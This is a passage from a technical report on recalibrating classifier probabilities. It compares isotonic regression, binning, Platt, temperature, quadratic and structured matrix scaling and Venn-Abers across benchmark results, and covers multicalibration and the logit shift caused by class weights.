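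Log loss is infinite because 15% of the cases given 0% will be positive. A larger calibration set makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the calibration set has n cases, n₊ of them positive. A new positive case has a 1/(n₊ + 1) chance of ranking below every positive in the calibration set, since each of the n₊ + 1 positives is equally likely to be the lowest. The base rate is about n₊/n, so about one new case in n is a positive that ranks this low. Where the classes overlap, isotonic regression gives nearly all of these cases exactly 0. Similarly, about one new case in n is a negative that ranks above every negative in the calibration set, and nearly all of these get exactly 1.

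After isotonic regression, a test set as large as the calibration set will contain about two infinite log losses on average. With 1,000 calibration cases and calibrated predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, isotonic regression typically sets every prediction below about 4% to zero.

Three modifications reduce the damage:

- **Clipping** keeps every output at least a small distance from 0 and 1. The log loss then depends heavily on that distance. In the ten-case example it is 3.4 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, 0.90 with a floor of 0.1% and 0.57 with a floor of 5%. A reported log loss for clipped isotonic regression may therefore say more about the software's floor than about the model.
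- **Interpolation** replaces the jumps with slopes. Scikit-learn draws straight lines between neighbouring steps, so a prediction of 30% in the example becomes 25%, but the flat stretches remain. Centred isotonic regression places each step's frequency at the middle of the step and joins these points. This removes most of the ties, and in the example it cuts the added Brier score from 0.0225 to 0.008. The zeros and ones at the two ends remain.
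- **Venn-Abers prediction** can't output 0 or 1. One of its two fits always adds a positive to the new case's group, so p₁ is above 0, and the other adds a negative, so p₀ is below 1. With ten cases it pulls predictions strongly towards 50%, and a calibrated model still gets worse, but only by 0.034 in log loss.

Berta and colleagues found the same contrast across 832 pairings of models and tabular datasets. Isotonic regression and its centred version each improved the average Brier score but raised average log loss by 0.16, whereas Venn-Abers improved both measures.

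Kull and colleagues provide evidence that the problem eases with more data. In their AdaBoost experiment, isotonic regression raised log loss on 18 of the 41 datasets. For all seven types of classifier they tried, its log loss tended to rank better against the other methods on larger datasets, although the correlation was close to zero for three of the seven. Scikit-learn's guide suggests that isotonic regression does at least as well as the sigmoid option above roughly 1,000 cases. The guide is comparing two corrections with each other, so this doesn't imply that either improves on a calibrated base model.

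Histogram binning creates ties by design, and Sun and colleagues work out the best compromise when each of B bins holds equally many cases. More bins mean fewer cases per bin and noisier frequencies, whereas fewer bins erase more differences between predictions. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the risk is

B/n + 1/B².

The risk bound is lowest when the number of bins, B, grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and the risk then shrinks like n^(−2/3). The bound assumes that the true frequency rises with the prediction and doesn't jump abruptly. In simulations, the risk was fairly flat around the best number of bins, so a developer doesn't need to choose it precisely.

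For the evenly spread, calibrated predictions, the risk with B bins and n cases is about B/(6n) + 1/(12B²), which is lowest at exactly B = n^(1/3). With 1,000 cases, the best number of bins is ten, which raises the Brier score by 0.0025. Platt scaling on logits would raise it by at most 0.0005. With a million cases, the increase from binning is a hundred times smaller, and the increase from Platt scaling is a thousand times smaller. Binning does better than a parametric method such as Platt scaling only if the true correction lies outside the parametric family, because the parametric method then has an error that more data cannot remove, while binning's error continues to shrink. Sun and colleagues' proof covers binning but not isotonic regression, which uses the labels to choose its steps.

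### Rows taken from training

The break-even table assumes that the calibration cases are additional to the training data. If they are taken from the training set instead, the base model also gets worse, which may explain part of CatBoost's losses after Venn-Abers recalibration.

The formula for estimation noise gives a rough estimate of how much log loss recalibration can add. Suppose a developer has 1,000 rows and trains a logistic regression with 50 coefficients. Its estimation noise is 50/2,000 = 0.025. Setting aside 200 rows for recalibration raises this to 50/1,600 = 0.031, and fitting a two-parameter correction on those rows adds another 0.005. Recalibration must therefore remove more than about 0.011 of log loss to improve the model, compared with 0.005 if the 200 rows had not been taken from the training data.

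A different split doesn't help much. Setting aside 100 rows makes the predictions worse by 0.013 because the correction becomes noisier, and setting aside 500 makes them worse by 0.027 because the model becomes noisier. With 100,000 rows, all these effects are a hundred times smaller.

The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since part of the smaller model's extra loss may be overconfidence that recalibration removes. There is no such simple formula for boosted trees and neural networks, but a developer can measure the extra loss from training on fewer rows by training one model on 80% of the rows and another on all of them, then comparing their losses on the same test cases.

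Cross-validation avoids most of this problem but introduces a smaller one, a mismatch between the correction and the final model. When scikit-learn fits one correction to pooled held-out predictions, those predictions come from copies of the model trained on only part of the data. The final model is trained on all of it and may be less overconfident than the copies, in which case the correction pulls its predictions slightly too far towards 50%. Averaging the predictions of several corrected copies avoids this mismatch, because each correction is applied to the copy it was fitted to. According to the guide, this also tends to be slightly more accurate, but the developer has to store and run every copy.

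### Corrections fitted to training predictions

Recalibration can shift predictions in the wrong direction if a developer tries to save data by fitting the correction to the model's predictions for its own training cases.

The boosted leaf from the earlier section held ten training cases, nine of them positive, although the true rate was 80%. After ten rounds it predicted 85%, already five points too high. Recalibrating on those ten cases would raise the prediction to their observed frequency of 90%. The error on new cases would double to ten points, and their expected log loss would rise from 0.510 to 0.545.

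Fitting the temperature T on the training cases does even more harm when a neural network classifies them all correctly, because every reduction in T then lowers the training log loss, so the best-fitting T is zero. The network in the earlier example was calibrated when its logits had a size of 2.2. Lowering T only as far as 0.275 would enlarge them to 8 and raise the test log loss from 0.325 to 0.800.

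Using more training cases doesn't solve this, because their labels have already shaped the model's predictions. Recalibrating on validation cases that were used only to choose the stopping point or the settings is a much milder form of the same mistake. Berta and colleagues found no visible harm from fitting a temperature this way, as the previous section described, but a correction with many parameters can overfit the reused cases more easily.

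### Too many parameters for many classes

With m classes, matrix scaling multiplies the m log-probabilities by an m × m matrix and adds m constants, giving m(m + 1) parameters. Adding the same numbers to every row of the matrix, or the same number to every constant, doesn't change the predictions, so only m² − 1 parameters are independent. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and constant, and 2m − 1 of these are independent. The table applies k/(2n) to a calibration set of 5,000 cases.

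| Method | Added log loss, 10 classes | Added log loss, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0019 | 0.020 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.0099 | 1.0 |

The last figure exceeds the WideResNet's entire log loss on CIFAR-100 in the previous section, which was about 0.8. The formula is only a rough guide with that many parameters, and the actual damage can be larger.

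Berta and colleagues tested matrix scaling on 20 pairs of image network and dataset. On average, it raised log loss by 7.6 and the Brier score by 0.10, and lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The average increase in log loss is very uncertain (about ±6.1), so a few extreme failures probably account for most of it. Temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.54 on the same 20 pairs.

The penalty on the parameters matters as well as their number. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues developed earlier, has the same parameters but adds separate penalties for the constants, the diagonal of the matrix and the off-diagonal entries. The strengths of these penalties depend on the numbers of calibration cases and classes. The method lowered log loss by 0.58 and had the best average Brier score of all the methods on these image tasks. Dirichlet calibration, which also penalises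 the off-diagonal entries but less suitably, barely changed the Brier score and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The k/(2n) formula applies to unpenalised fits, and a well-chosen penalty can make the effective number of parameters much smaller.

Correcting each class separately avoids the large matrix but fails in other ways when there are many classes. On ImageNet, each of the 1,000 classes contains about 0.1% of the images. If histogram binning sorts a class's predictions into ten equal groups, the top group holds 10% of all images, so at most 1% of that group can belong to the class. A typical image lands in the top group for about 100 classes, and these classes all get nearly the same small probability. Berta and colleagues found that this version of histogram binning reduced accuracy by 74 percentage points, averaged over eight ImageNet models. Isotonic regression, also applied to each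 class separately, reduced accuracy by only one point but raised log loss by 4.6.

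## Across many models and datasets, how often does recalibration help?

Recalibration clearly helps most image classifiers but makes little difference to a typical well-tuned tabular model. The broadest evidence comes from *CalArena*, in which Berta and colleagues applied up to 19 recalibration methods to 1,791 model-dataset pairs. Most of these models were tuned, whereas the earlier study used 21 untuned classifiers.

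### Where the predictions came from

Berta and colleagues trained no base models themselves. They collected predictions that other researchers had stored and fitted the corrections to those.

*TabRepo* (Salinas and Erickson, 2023) supplied the predictions of eight classical tabular models: the three main boosting libraries, random forests, a more randomised variant of them, a linear model and two standard neural networks. The "advanced" tabular models come from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). Berta and colleagues took the 11 models that scored above a fixed threshold on its leaderboard in April 2026, none of which is a boosted tree. Eight of them, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on other tables, and the other three (TabM, RealMLP and ModernNCA) learn each dataset from scratch. The vision predictions come from Hekler and colleagues and from an older collection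 of ResNets, DenseNets and similar networks.

For most of the tabular models, the collections contain one default configuration and 200 random ones per dataset. Berta and colleagues used the configuration with the best validation AUC on two-class datasets and the best validation log loss on datasets with more classes.

Salinas and Erickson did not have to set aside training data to calibrate the classical models. They trained eight copies of each model by cross-validation and pooled the held-out predictions, which cover every training row, so the calibration set is as large as the training set. If recalibration makes one of these models worse, the reason can't be that it had fewer rows to train on, though that could be the reason for CatBoost in the earlier study.

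### What a win rate measures

Berta and colleagues rank the methods mainly by win rate. On one model-dataset pair, a method's win rate is the share of its competitors that have a worse Brier score on the test data:

win rate = number of competitors beaten / (number of methods − 1).

They then average the win rate over all pairs. They also count the base model without recalibration as a method, so if it beats 10 of 19 corrections on a pair, its win rate for that pair is 0.53.

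| Models and task | Datasets | Pairs | Best win rate | Base model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 104 | 832 | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Advanced tabular, two classes | 30 | 314 | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Vision, two classes | 3 | 13 | Above 0.8 | Below 0.2 |
| Classical tabular, several classes | 65 | 520 | Almost 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Advanced tabular, several classes | 8 | 84 | Not stated | Not stated |
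| Vision, several classes | 6 | 20 | Almost 0.95 | Below 0.2 |
| Vision, ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 1 | 8 | Almost 1 | Not stated |

On the classical two-class tasks, Berta and colleagues conclude that no recalibration method consistently improves on the base model. On the vision tasks outside ImageNet, more than four fifths of the recalibration methods outperform the base model.

The base model's win rate depends on which recalibration methods it is compared with, so a rate of 0.5 doesn't mean that recalibration helps half the time. If ten methods always help and nine always do harm, the base model's win rate is 9/19, or 0.47, but a developer who picks one of the ten good methods gains every time. *CalArena* includes several kinds of binning that do badly on tabular data, which raises the base model's win rate.

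The published results don't report how often the best correction beat the base model in a direct comparison, but the win rates allow a rough estimate if we assume each method has a fixed strength, as in the Elo ratings that Berta and colleagues also compute. On the classical two-class pairs, the best method's win rate of 0.6 gives it odds of 1.5 against an average competitor, and the base model's 0.5 gives it odds of 1, so the best method would beat the base model on about 1.5/2.5 = 60% of pairs. The same calculation gives more than 90% for the vision models. The assumption is doubtful for the base model, which probably beats nearly every correction on datasets where it is already calibrated and probably loses to nearly all of them where it is badly calibrated.

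An earlier comparison on TabRepo's predictions was more favourable to recalibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, compared a smaller set of methods on the same number of two-class datasets. Every method except isotonic regression ranked significantly better by log loss than leaving the predictions alone. They averaged the results across seven kinds of model and three test folds before ranking the methods on each dataset, so one large gain could outweigh several small losses, which cannot happen with a win rate because it ignores the size of each gain.

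### Average changes on two-class tasks

The table gives the average improvement in Brier score and then in log loss for the two-class tasks in *CalArena*. A minus sign means recalibration made the predictions worse.

| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 / 0.013 | 0.0025 / 0.014 | 0.032 / 0.97 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 / 0.012 | 0.0025 / 0.014 | 0.032 / 1.12 |
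| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0030 / 0.011 | 0.0025 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 1.02 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 / 0.016 | 0.0016 / 0.013 | 0.035 / 1.15 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 / 0.013 | 0.0014 / 0.012 | 0.028 / 1.02 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 / −0.162 | 0.0015 / −0.029 | 0.030 / −0.23 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 / 0.010 | 0.0005 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 1.10 |
| Binning into equal-sized groups | −0.0044 / −0.125 | −0.0030 / −0.030 | 0.026 / −0.31 |

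Recalibration improved the Brier score of the vision models roughly ten times as much as that of the tabular ones. Their gains in log loss look even larger, but a few extreme errors must account for much of them. Log loss can't fall below zero, so an average reduction of 1.15 means that the uncorrected models averaged at least 1.15, much worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every image. Otherwise useful models can average that much only if some of their predictions were very close to 0 or 1 and wrong. The exact size of the gain is also unreliable, because it comes from only 13 pairs across three datasets.

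In all three groups, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score, but it worsened the average log loss because it can output exactly 0 or 1. The binning results again show the conflict between ECE and the Brier score described in the first section. On the classical models, binning with equal-sized bins reduced ECE by 0.024, compared with 0.009 for quadratic scaling.

In the classical tabular results, recalibration also looks better by average score than by win rate. Of the 19 corrections, 17 improved the average Brier score, even though the base model won about half its comparisons. Platt scaling on probabilities improved the average by 0.0016 but had a lower win rate than the base model. Probably a minority of badly calibrated models gained a lot, while many others lost a little.

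This spread makes the averages uncertain. Quadratic scaling's average gain on the classical models is 0.0036 ± 0.0039, a 95% interval that just includes zero. On the advanced models the interval is wider relative to the gain (0.0025 ± 0.0047), although quadratic scaling won more than 70% of its comparisons there. A method can often give small improvements and still have an uncertain average gain when a few datasets dominate the average.

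### Quadratic scaling

Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling on logits. If x is the base model's logit,

new probability = σ(γx² + αx + β).

Berta and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 paper, after working out which correction a simple model would need. Suppose the logits follow a normal distribution in each class, with mean m₀ and variance v₀ for the negatives and m₁ and v₁ for the positives. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the true probability exactly, with

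γ = 1/(2v₀) − 1/(2v₁), α = m₁/v₁ − m₀/v₀, and β = ½·log(v₀/v₁) + m₀²/(2v₀) − m₁²/(2v₁).

The squared term vanishes, leaving Platt scaling on logits, only when the two variances are equal, and nothing in ordinary training makes them so.

With means of −2 and 2 and both variances equal to 4, the formulas give γ = 0, α = 1 and β = 0, so the model is already calibrated. If the positives are more spread out, with a variance of 6, the low predictions become much too low:

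| Base model's prediction | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 6.3% | 17.7% | 49.1% | 85.8% | 98.1% |

The model's highest prediction is almost exactly right, but its lowest understates the risk by a factor of more than three. Temperature scaling can't raise the 1.8% without also lowering the 98.2%. Platt scaling on logits could match both ends, but would then turn the 50% prediction into 65%. Quadratic scaling can fit the whole curve, and beta calibration can come close because it allows different slopes for low and high predictions. These last two methods had nearly identical results in *CalArena*.

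Quadratic scaling can reverse the order of some cases because a parabola eventually turns back. In this example, it does so only for predictions below about 0.005%, but a fit to a small calibration set could put the turning point among ordinary predictions. In Berta and colleagues' 2025 experiments, quadratic scaling did about as well as the simpler methods on small calibration sets and better on larger ones.

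### Structured matrix scaling

With several classes, the same reasoning leads to a full matrix of parameters. If the logits are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix in every class, matrix scaling is the right correction. Unequal covariances would also require squared terms, which Berta and colleagues left out to limit the number of parameters.

Plain matrix scaling made test results worse on almost half of the 65 multiclass datasets in the 2025 paper. Structured matrix scaling penalises each departure from temperature scaling. It first applies temperature scaling and then computes the new logit for class i as

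(1 + vᵢ)zᵢ + sum over the other classes j of Mᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ,

where z contains the temperature-scaled log-probabilities. With m classes and n calibration cases, it minimises

average log loss + (m/n)·(‖b‖² + ‖v‖²) + (m(m − 1)/n)·‖M‖².

If v, M and b are all zero, the method reduces to temperature scaling. The penalties keep these parameters close to zero when data are scarce and loosen as n grows. With 10 classes and 1,000 cases, the penalty weight is 0.01 for the constants and slopes and 0.09 for the terms that link different classes. With 100 classes and 5,000 cases, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98, so the method uses the links between classes only where the evidence for them is strong.

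Berta and colleagues also tuned the penalty strengths on half of the datasets, but they kept these simple values because the tuned ones did no better on the other half. In that study, structured matrix scaling lowered the average log loss by 0.021, whereas plain matrix scaling raised it by 0.064.

The same researchers designed *CalArena*, quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, and they developed the two scaling methods partly on TabRepo's predictions, so the classical tabular results are not an independent test of either method. On the advanced models, which played no part in that development, the two methods still did well but no longer stood out. Quadratic scaling tied with beta calibration and Platt scaling on logits. Structured matrix scaling did about as well as vector scaling and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve and penalises its curvature. The researchers' software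 package, *Probmetrics*, uses quadratic scaling by default for two classes and structured matrix scaling for more.

### Advanced tabular models with several classes

The case for recalibration is weakest for the advanced tabular models on tasks with more than two classes. This table uses the same format as the earlier one.

| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Vision (without ImageNet) |
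|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 / 0.022 | 0.0002 / 0.001 | 0.052 / 0.58 |
| Spline calibration | 0.0052 / 0.016 | 0.0003 / −0.003 | 0.044 / 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0045 / −0.139 | −0.0006 / −0.277 | 0.042 / −0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 / 0.002 | −0.0002 / 0.001 | 0.041 / 0.54 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0006 / −0.000 | −0.0030 / −0.008 | 0.041 / 0.53 |
| Binning into equal-sized groups | −0.0439 / −0.169 | −0.0181 / −0.265 | −0.051 / −0.17 |

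For the advanced models, the largest average gain in Brier score was 0.0003. If the score adds up the squared errors over all classes, as is usual, this equals the gain from correcting two class probabilities by about 1.2 percentage points in every prediction. Of the 19 recalibration methods, 14 had a worse average Brier score than the base model. For eight of them, including Venn-Abers, the 95% interval contains only worse scores.

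Boosted trees did particularly badly as recalibration functions here. Berta and colleagues trained small CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost models to correct the base model's probabilities. CatBoost reduced ECE by 0.004, more than any other method, but it worsened the Brier score by 0.0014 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

No method's average gain in Brier score was clearly different from zero. Spline calibration's, for example, was 0.0003 ± 0.0005. But this is an average over 84 pairs, so it doesn't show that every model was calibrated. The average would also be 0.0003 if eight pairs gained 0.003 each and the other 76 didn't change, and it would be zero if half the pairs gained 0.005 and half lost as much. In either case, a developer who skipped recalibration because the average gain was near zero could miss a real improvement.

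The intervals are also too narrow. Berta and colleagues calculated them as if the 84 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from only eight datasets, and a problem with one dataset, such as unusually noisy labels, could affect all the models trained on it. For the other tabular groups, they used the number of datasets instead, which is safer. The log-loss results for the advanced models are slightly more encouraging, since structured matrix scaling gained 0.0011 ± 0.0009, but this interval also treats the pairs as independent.

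### How the choice of base models affects the results

Selecting the two-class models by AUC could have left more miscalibration for recalibration to remove. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Doubling every logit turns an 80% prediction into 94% but leaves the AUC unchanged, so selecting by AUC doesn't favour calibrated configurations over overconfident ones. For tasks with more than two classes, Berta and colleagues selected the models by log loss, which does penalise overconfidence.

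The advanced models fit this explanation, with a best average gain of 0.0025 on two-class tasks and 0.0003 on multiclass tasks. The classical models don't, because their best gain was larger on multiclass tasks (0.0065) than on two-class tasks (0.0036), and the base model's win rate was lower on multiclass tasks. The datasets differ between the two groups of tasks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule. A fair test would reselect the two-class models by log loss and repeat the recalibration on the same datasets. TabRepo contains the predictions needed for this.

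Even with two classes, the selection depended partly on calibration. According to the 2025 paper, early stopping for the boosted trees and neural networks in TabRepo used validation log loss, so log loss determined how long the models trained, while AUC determined the learning rate, depth and other settings.

A second feature of the data probably makes recalibration look less useful than it could be. Each prediction in TabRepo's calibration sets comes from one copy of the model, but Salinas and Erickson average all eight copies to predict the test cases. Averaging makes predictions less extreme. If four copies give a case 95% and four give it 65%, the average is 80%. Suppose 80% is the true probability and the individual copies are overconfident enough to need a temperature of 1.5. Applying that temperature to the average would lower it to 72%, because it corrects for overconfidence that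 averaging had already removed.

The base models in this part of the benchmark are therefore small ensembles, and a developer who deploys a single boosted model may gain more from recalibration. The pretrained models in TabArena have a different mismatch. Erickson and colleagues refit them on all the training and validation rows instead of averaging eight copies, so the final model was fitted on slightly more data than the ones that produced the calibration predictions.

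The calibration cases were also used in choosing the configuration and the stopping point, which Berta and colleagues acknowledge departs from standard practice. They argue that this did no serious damage because recalibration still improved average results on separate test data.

### Why the vision models gained more

The difference between the image and tabular results probably comes more from how the models were trained than from the type of data. Many of the vision networks are of the kind that Guo and colleagues found overconfident in 2017. The 2025 paper gives individual results for some of them, and the table shows how much log loss fell after recalibration.

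| Data and network | Temperature scaling | Structured matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 0.134 | 0.273 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.047 | Not run |

Temperature scaling helped the large networks trained on CIFAR's small datasets the most, as one would expect if they had memorised their training images. It helped the much smaller LeNet-5 less. More than half of LeNet-5's total improvement required parameters that differ between classes, so its main problem was not general overconfidence, which a single temperature would have corrected.

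ImageNet has far more training images, and recalibration helped its networks much less. Across the eight ImageNet models in *CalArena*, the largest average gain in Brier score was 0.0042, about a twelfth of the best gain on the other multiclass vision tasks. That gain came from ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and an equal probability for every class. It won almost all its comparisons on Brier score, but ordinary temperature scaling reduced log loss more (by 0.040, compared with 0.026).

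So recalibration can help a vision model as little as it helps a tabular one. The gain of 0.0042 on ImageNet is no larger than the best average gain for classical tabular models with several classes.

### Can boosted trees be separated from the rest?

CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost account for three of the eight classical models, or 312 of the 832 two-class pairs. *CalArena* reports only averages over all eight, which could hide large differences between them. Even if the boosted trees had gained nothing from quadratic scaling, an average gain of 0.0058 across the other five models would produce the overall figure of 0.0036. The 2025 paper plots its results separately for each kind of model but doesn't give the underlying numbers.

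Berta and colleagues have publicly released the benchmark's predictions, a results file for each recalibration method, and an index listing the model, dataset and calibration-set size for every pair. Anyone could use these to count how often each correction improved each boosting library's predictions, and to check whether the gains depend on the number of calibration cases. The advanced group can't fill the gap because it contains no boosted trees.

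## Does a calibrated model stay calibrated for subgroups, with class weights and on new data?

The benchmarks measured calibration over whole test sets drawn from the same source as the training data. A model can be calibrated on such a test set and still be miscalibrated for a subgroup, or for everyone once the population changes. Class weights, which many developers use when positives are rare, cause miscalibration by training the model towards the wrong probabilities.

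### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of falling ill. Half belong to group A, whose true rate is 40%, and half to group B, whose true rate is 20%. About 300 of the 1,000 fall ill, so the model is calibrated for the patients as a whole, but its prediction is 10 percentage points too low for group A and 10 too high for group B.

Ordinary recalibration can't fix this, because all 1,000 patients have the same prediction. A correction that also uses the group can predict 40% and 20%. This lowers the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, and the 0.01 difference was part of the model's refinement error.

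Multicalibration is the stronger property that this model lacks. It requires calibration within every group g in a chosen collection:

P(Y = 1 given f(X) = p and X in g) = p.

The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, as over 60 and as a woman over 60. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed the idea in research on discrimination, together with an algorithm. The algorithm looks for a group and a range of predictions where outcomes are, on average, higher or lower than predicted by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions by the average error and repeats until it finds no more errors above the tolerance.

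With unlimited data, this shift can only help. If a region holds a share s of the cases and its predictions are off by d on average, the shift lowers the expected Brier score by s·d². In the example, each group's shift lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that multicalibration need not raise expected loss, provided the developer accepts a more complex model.

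Each shift is estimated from limited data, so it adds noise. At a true rate of 30%, correcting an error of ten points improves predictions on average once a region has more than 21 calibration cases, but correcting an error of two points requires more than 525. Twenty groups and ten ranges of predictions make 200 such regions. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that standard algorithms need on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases to reach a multicalibration error of ε, and that the best possible rate is about 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 requires 160,000 cases at the first rate and 8,000 at the second.

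### Did calibrated models need a correction by group?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, using five tabular, two language and two image datasets with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared uncorrected models with ordinary recalibration and with two multicalibration algorithms, the original (HKRR) and a newer family (HJZ). The corrections used varying amounts of data held out from training. The researchers ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular data alone.

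They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. The table gives the results for MEPS, a survey of medical spending and the smallest of the tabular datasets.

| Base model | Error over all cases | Worst group, uncorrected | Worst group, isotonic regression | Worst group, HJZ | Worst group, HKRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
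| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.104 |

Neither algorithm significantly improved the three models that were well calibrated overall, but the other three models did improve. The uncorrected worst-group errors were about 0.085, compared with overall errors of about 0.02. Some of that gap is noise, because some groups are small and taking the maximum tends to select a group whose error is high by chance.

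HKRR has the same error and the same accuracy for all six base models. Its accuracy is 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. The most likely explanation is that the best setting gave HKRR all the training data and left none for the base model. In that case, HKRR was acting as a separate, weaker classifier.

On three of the other tabular datasets, the algorithms reduced the worst-group error of well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where the algorithms reduced it by 0.03 to 0.07 for the neural network, random forest and logistic regression. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to worse calibration before the correction. HMDA was also where they saw a clear loss of accuracy. The neural network's worst-group error was lowest with 40% of the training data held out, but its accuracy was then about 2% lower than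 with 10% held out, where it was highest.

The algorithms did better on text and images, where data were plentiful. HKRR lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on tissue images. Even there, a correction by group wasn't always necessary. For a language model that detects toxic comments, both algorithms lowered the worst-group error from 0.060 to 0.043, but plain isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.032.

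Hansen and colleagues' results suggest that good overall calibration usually extends to groups defined by a few recorded attributes. They tested no boosted trees, so their results don't show whether this holds for XGBoost or CatBoost.

### MCGrad and its guard against harm

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta applies to hundreds of models. MCGrad starts from the base model's logits and trains boosted trees to correct them. The trees receive the original features and the model's prediction, so they can split on a group and a range of predictions at once. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. The corrected predictions then replace the earlier ones as the extra feature for the next round.

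MCGrad uses early stopping to avoid making predictions worse. It sets some labelled cases aside and keeps only the rounds before the log loss on those cases first rises. If the first round raises the loss, MCGrad returns the base model unchanged. As a second guard, it uses the same limit on small leaves as XGBoost, but sets it at 20 instead of 1, so a leaf of cases predicted at 1% needs about 2,000 of them.

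Tax and colleagues ran live comparisons on one of Meta's platforms for 27 boosted models that already used Platt scaling. Replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad gave significantly better results for 24 of them. On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods.

| Change with MCGrad | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
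| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Change exceeded by the worst tenth of models | +0.02% | +1.75% |

Calibration can't explain all of these gains. Platt scaling can't change how cases are ranked, but for one of the 27 models, a measure that depends only on ranking rose from 0.53 to 0.66 with MCGrad. MCGrad's trees must have captured patterns that the base model had missed. Training the base model further might have captured some of them too, but Tax and colleagues didn't test that.

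Tax and colleagues examined some of the models in the worst tenth and found that mistakes in setting up the data explained most of the failures. In some cases the training and test sets clearly came from different populations. Early stopping protects against a correction that fails on cases similar to the held-out ones, but we can't tell from those how it will perform on different cases.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon have since proved that this kind of boosting reaches multicalibration if the trees are flexible enough and the predictions are rounded once at the end. It still needs large samples, because more flexible trees need more data.

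### Class weights shift every logit by a constant

When positives are rare, developers often multiply the loss on each positive case by a weight w. For a case with true probability q and prediction p, the expected loss becomes

−wq · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = wq/(wq + 1 − q), so the weight multiplies the odds by w. With w = 10, a true probability of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) becomes a prediction of 34% (odds of 10 to 19).

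| True probability | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with w = 10 | 9% | 34% | 71% | 91% | 98% |

Multiplying the odds by w adds log w to the logit, and subtracting it again restores the true probability:

corrected logit = predicted logit − log w.

For w = 10, the constant is 2.30. The correction has no fitted parameters, so it needs no calibration set and adds no estimation noise. It is also one-to-one, so it leaves refinement error unchanged.

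Resampling has the same effect when it changes only the number of training cases in each class, as when random undersampling discards negatives or random oversampling duplicates positives. In this case, w is the factor by which resampling raises the ratio of positives to negatives. Balancing a dataset with 1% positives gives w = 99 and a log-odds shift of 4.60.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured these shifts for logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, and tested random undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to every logit to make the average prediction right. After balancing, the median intercept was −4.5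 or lower with 1% positives and −2.1 or lower with 10%. The formula gives −4.60 and −2.20.

They found the same on real data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours. In the training set, 19% of the tumours were malignant, so the formula predicts an intercept of −1.44. The intercepts after balancing were between −1.32 and −1.50, compared with about 0.05 without balancing.

Balancing did not compensate for this by improving ranking. At a threshold of 50%, it raised the share of malignant tumours detected from about 30% to about 70%, but lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19% had the same effect. By the formula, a model trained with w = 10 predicts more than 50% exactly when the true probability exceeds 1/11, so the weight only moves the threshold.

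### Boosted models trained on resampled data

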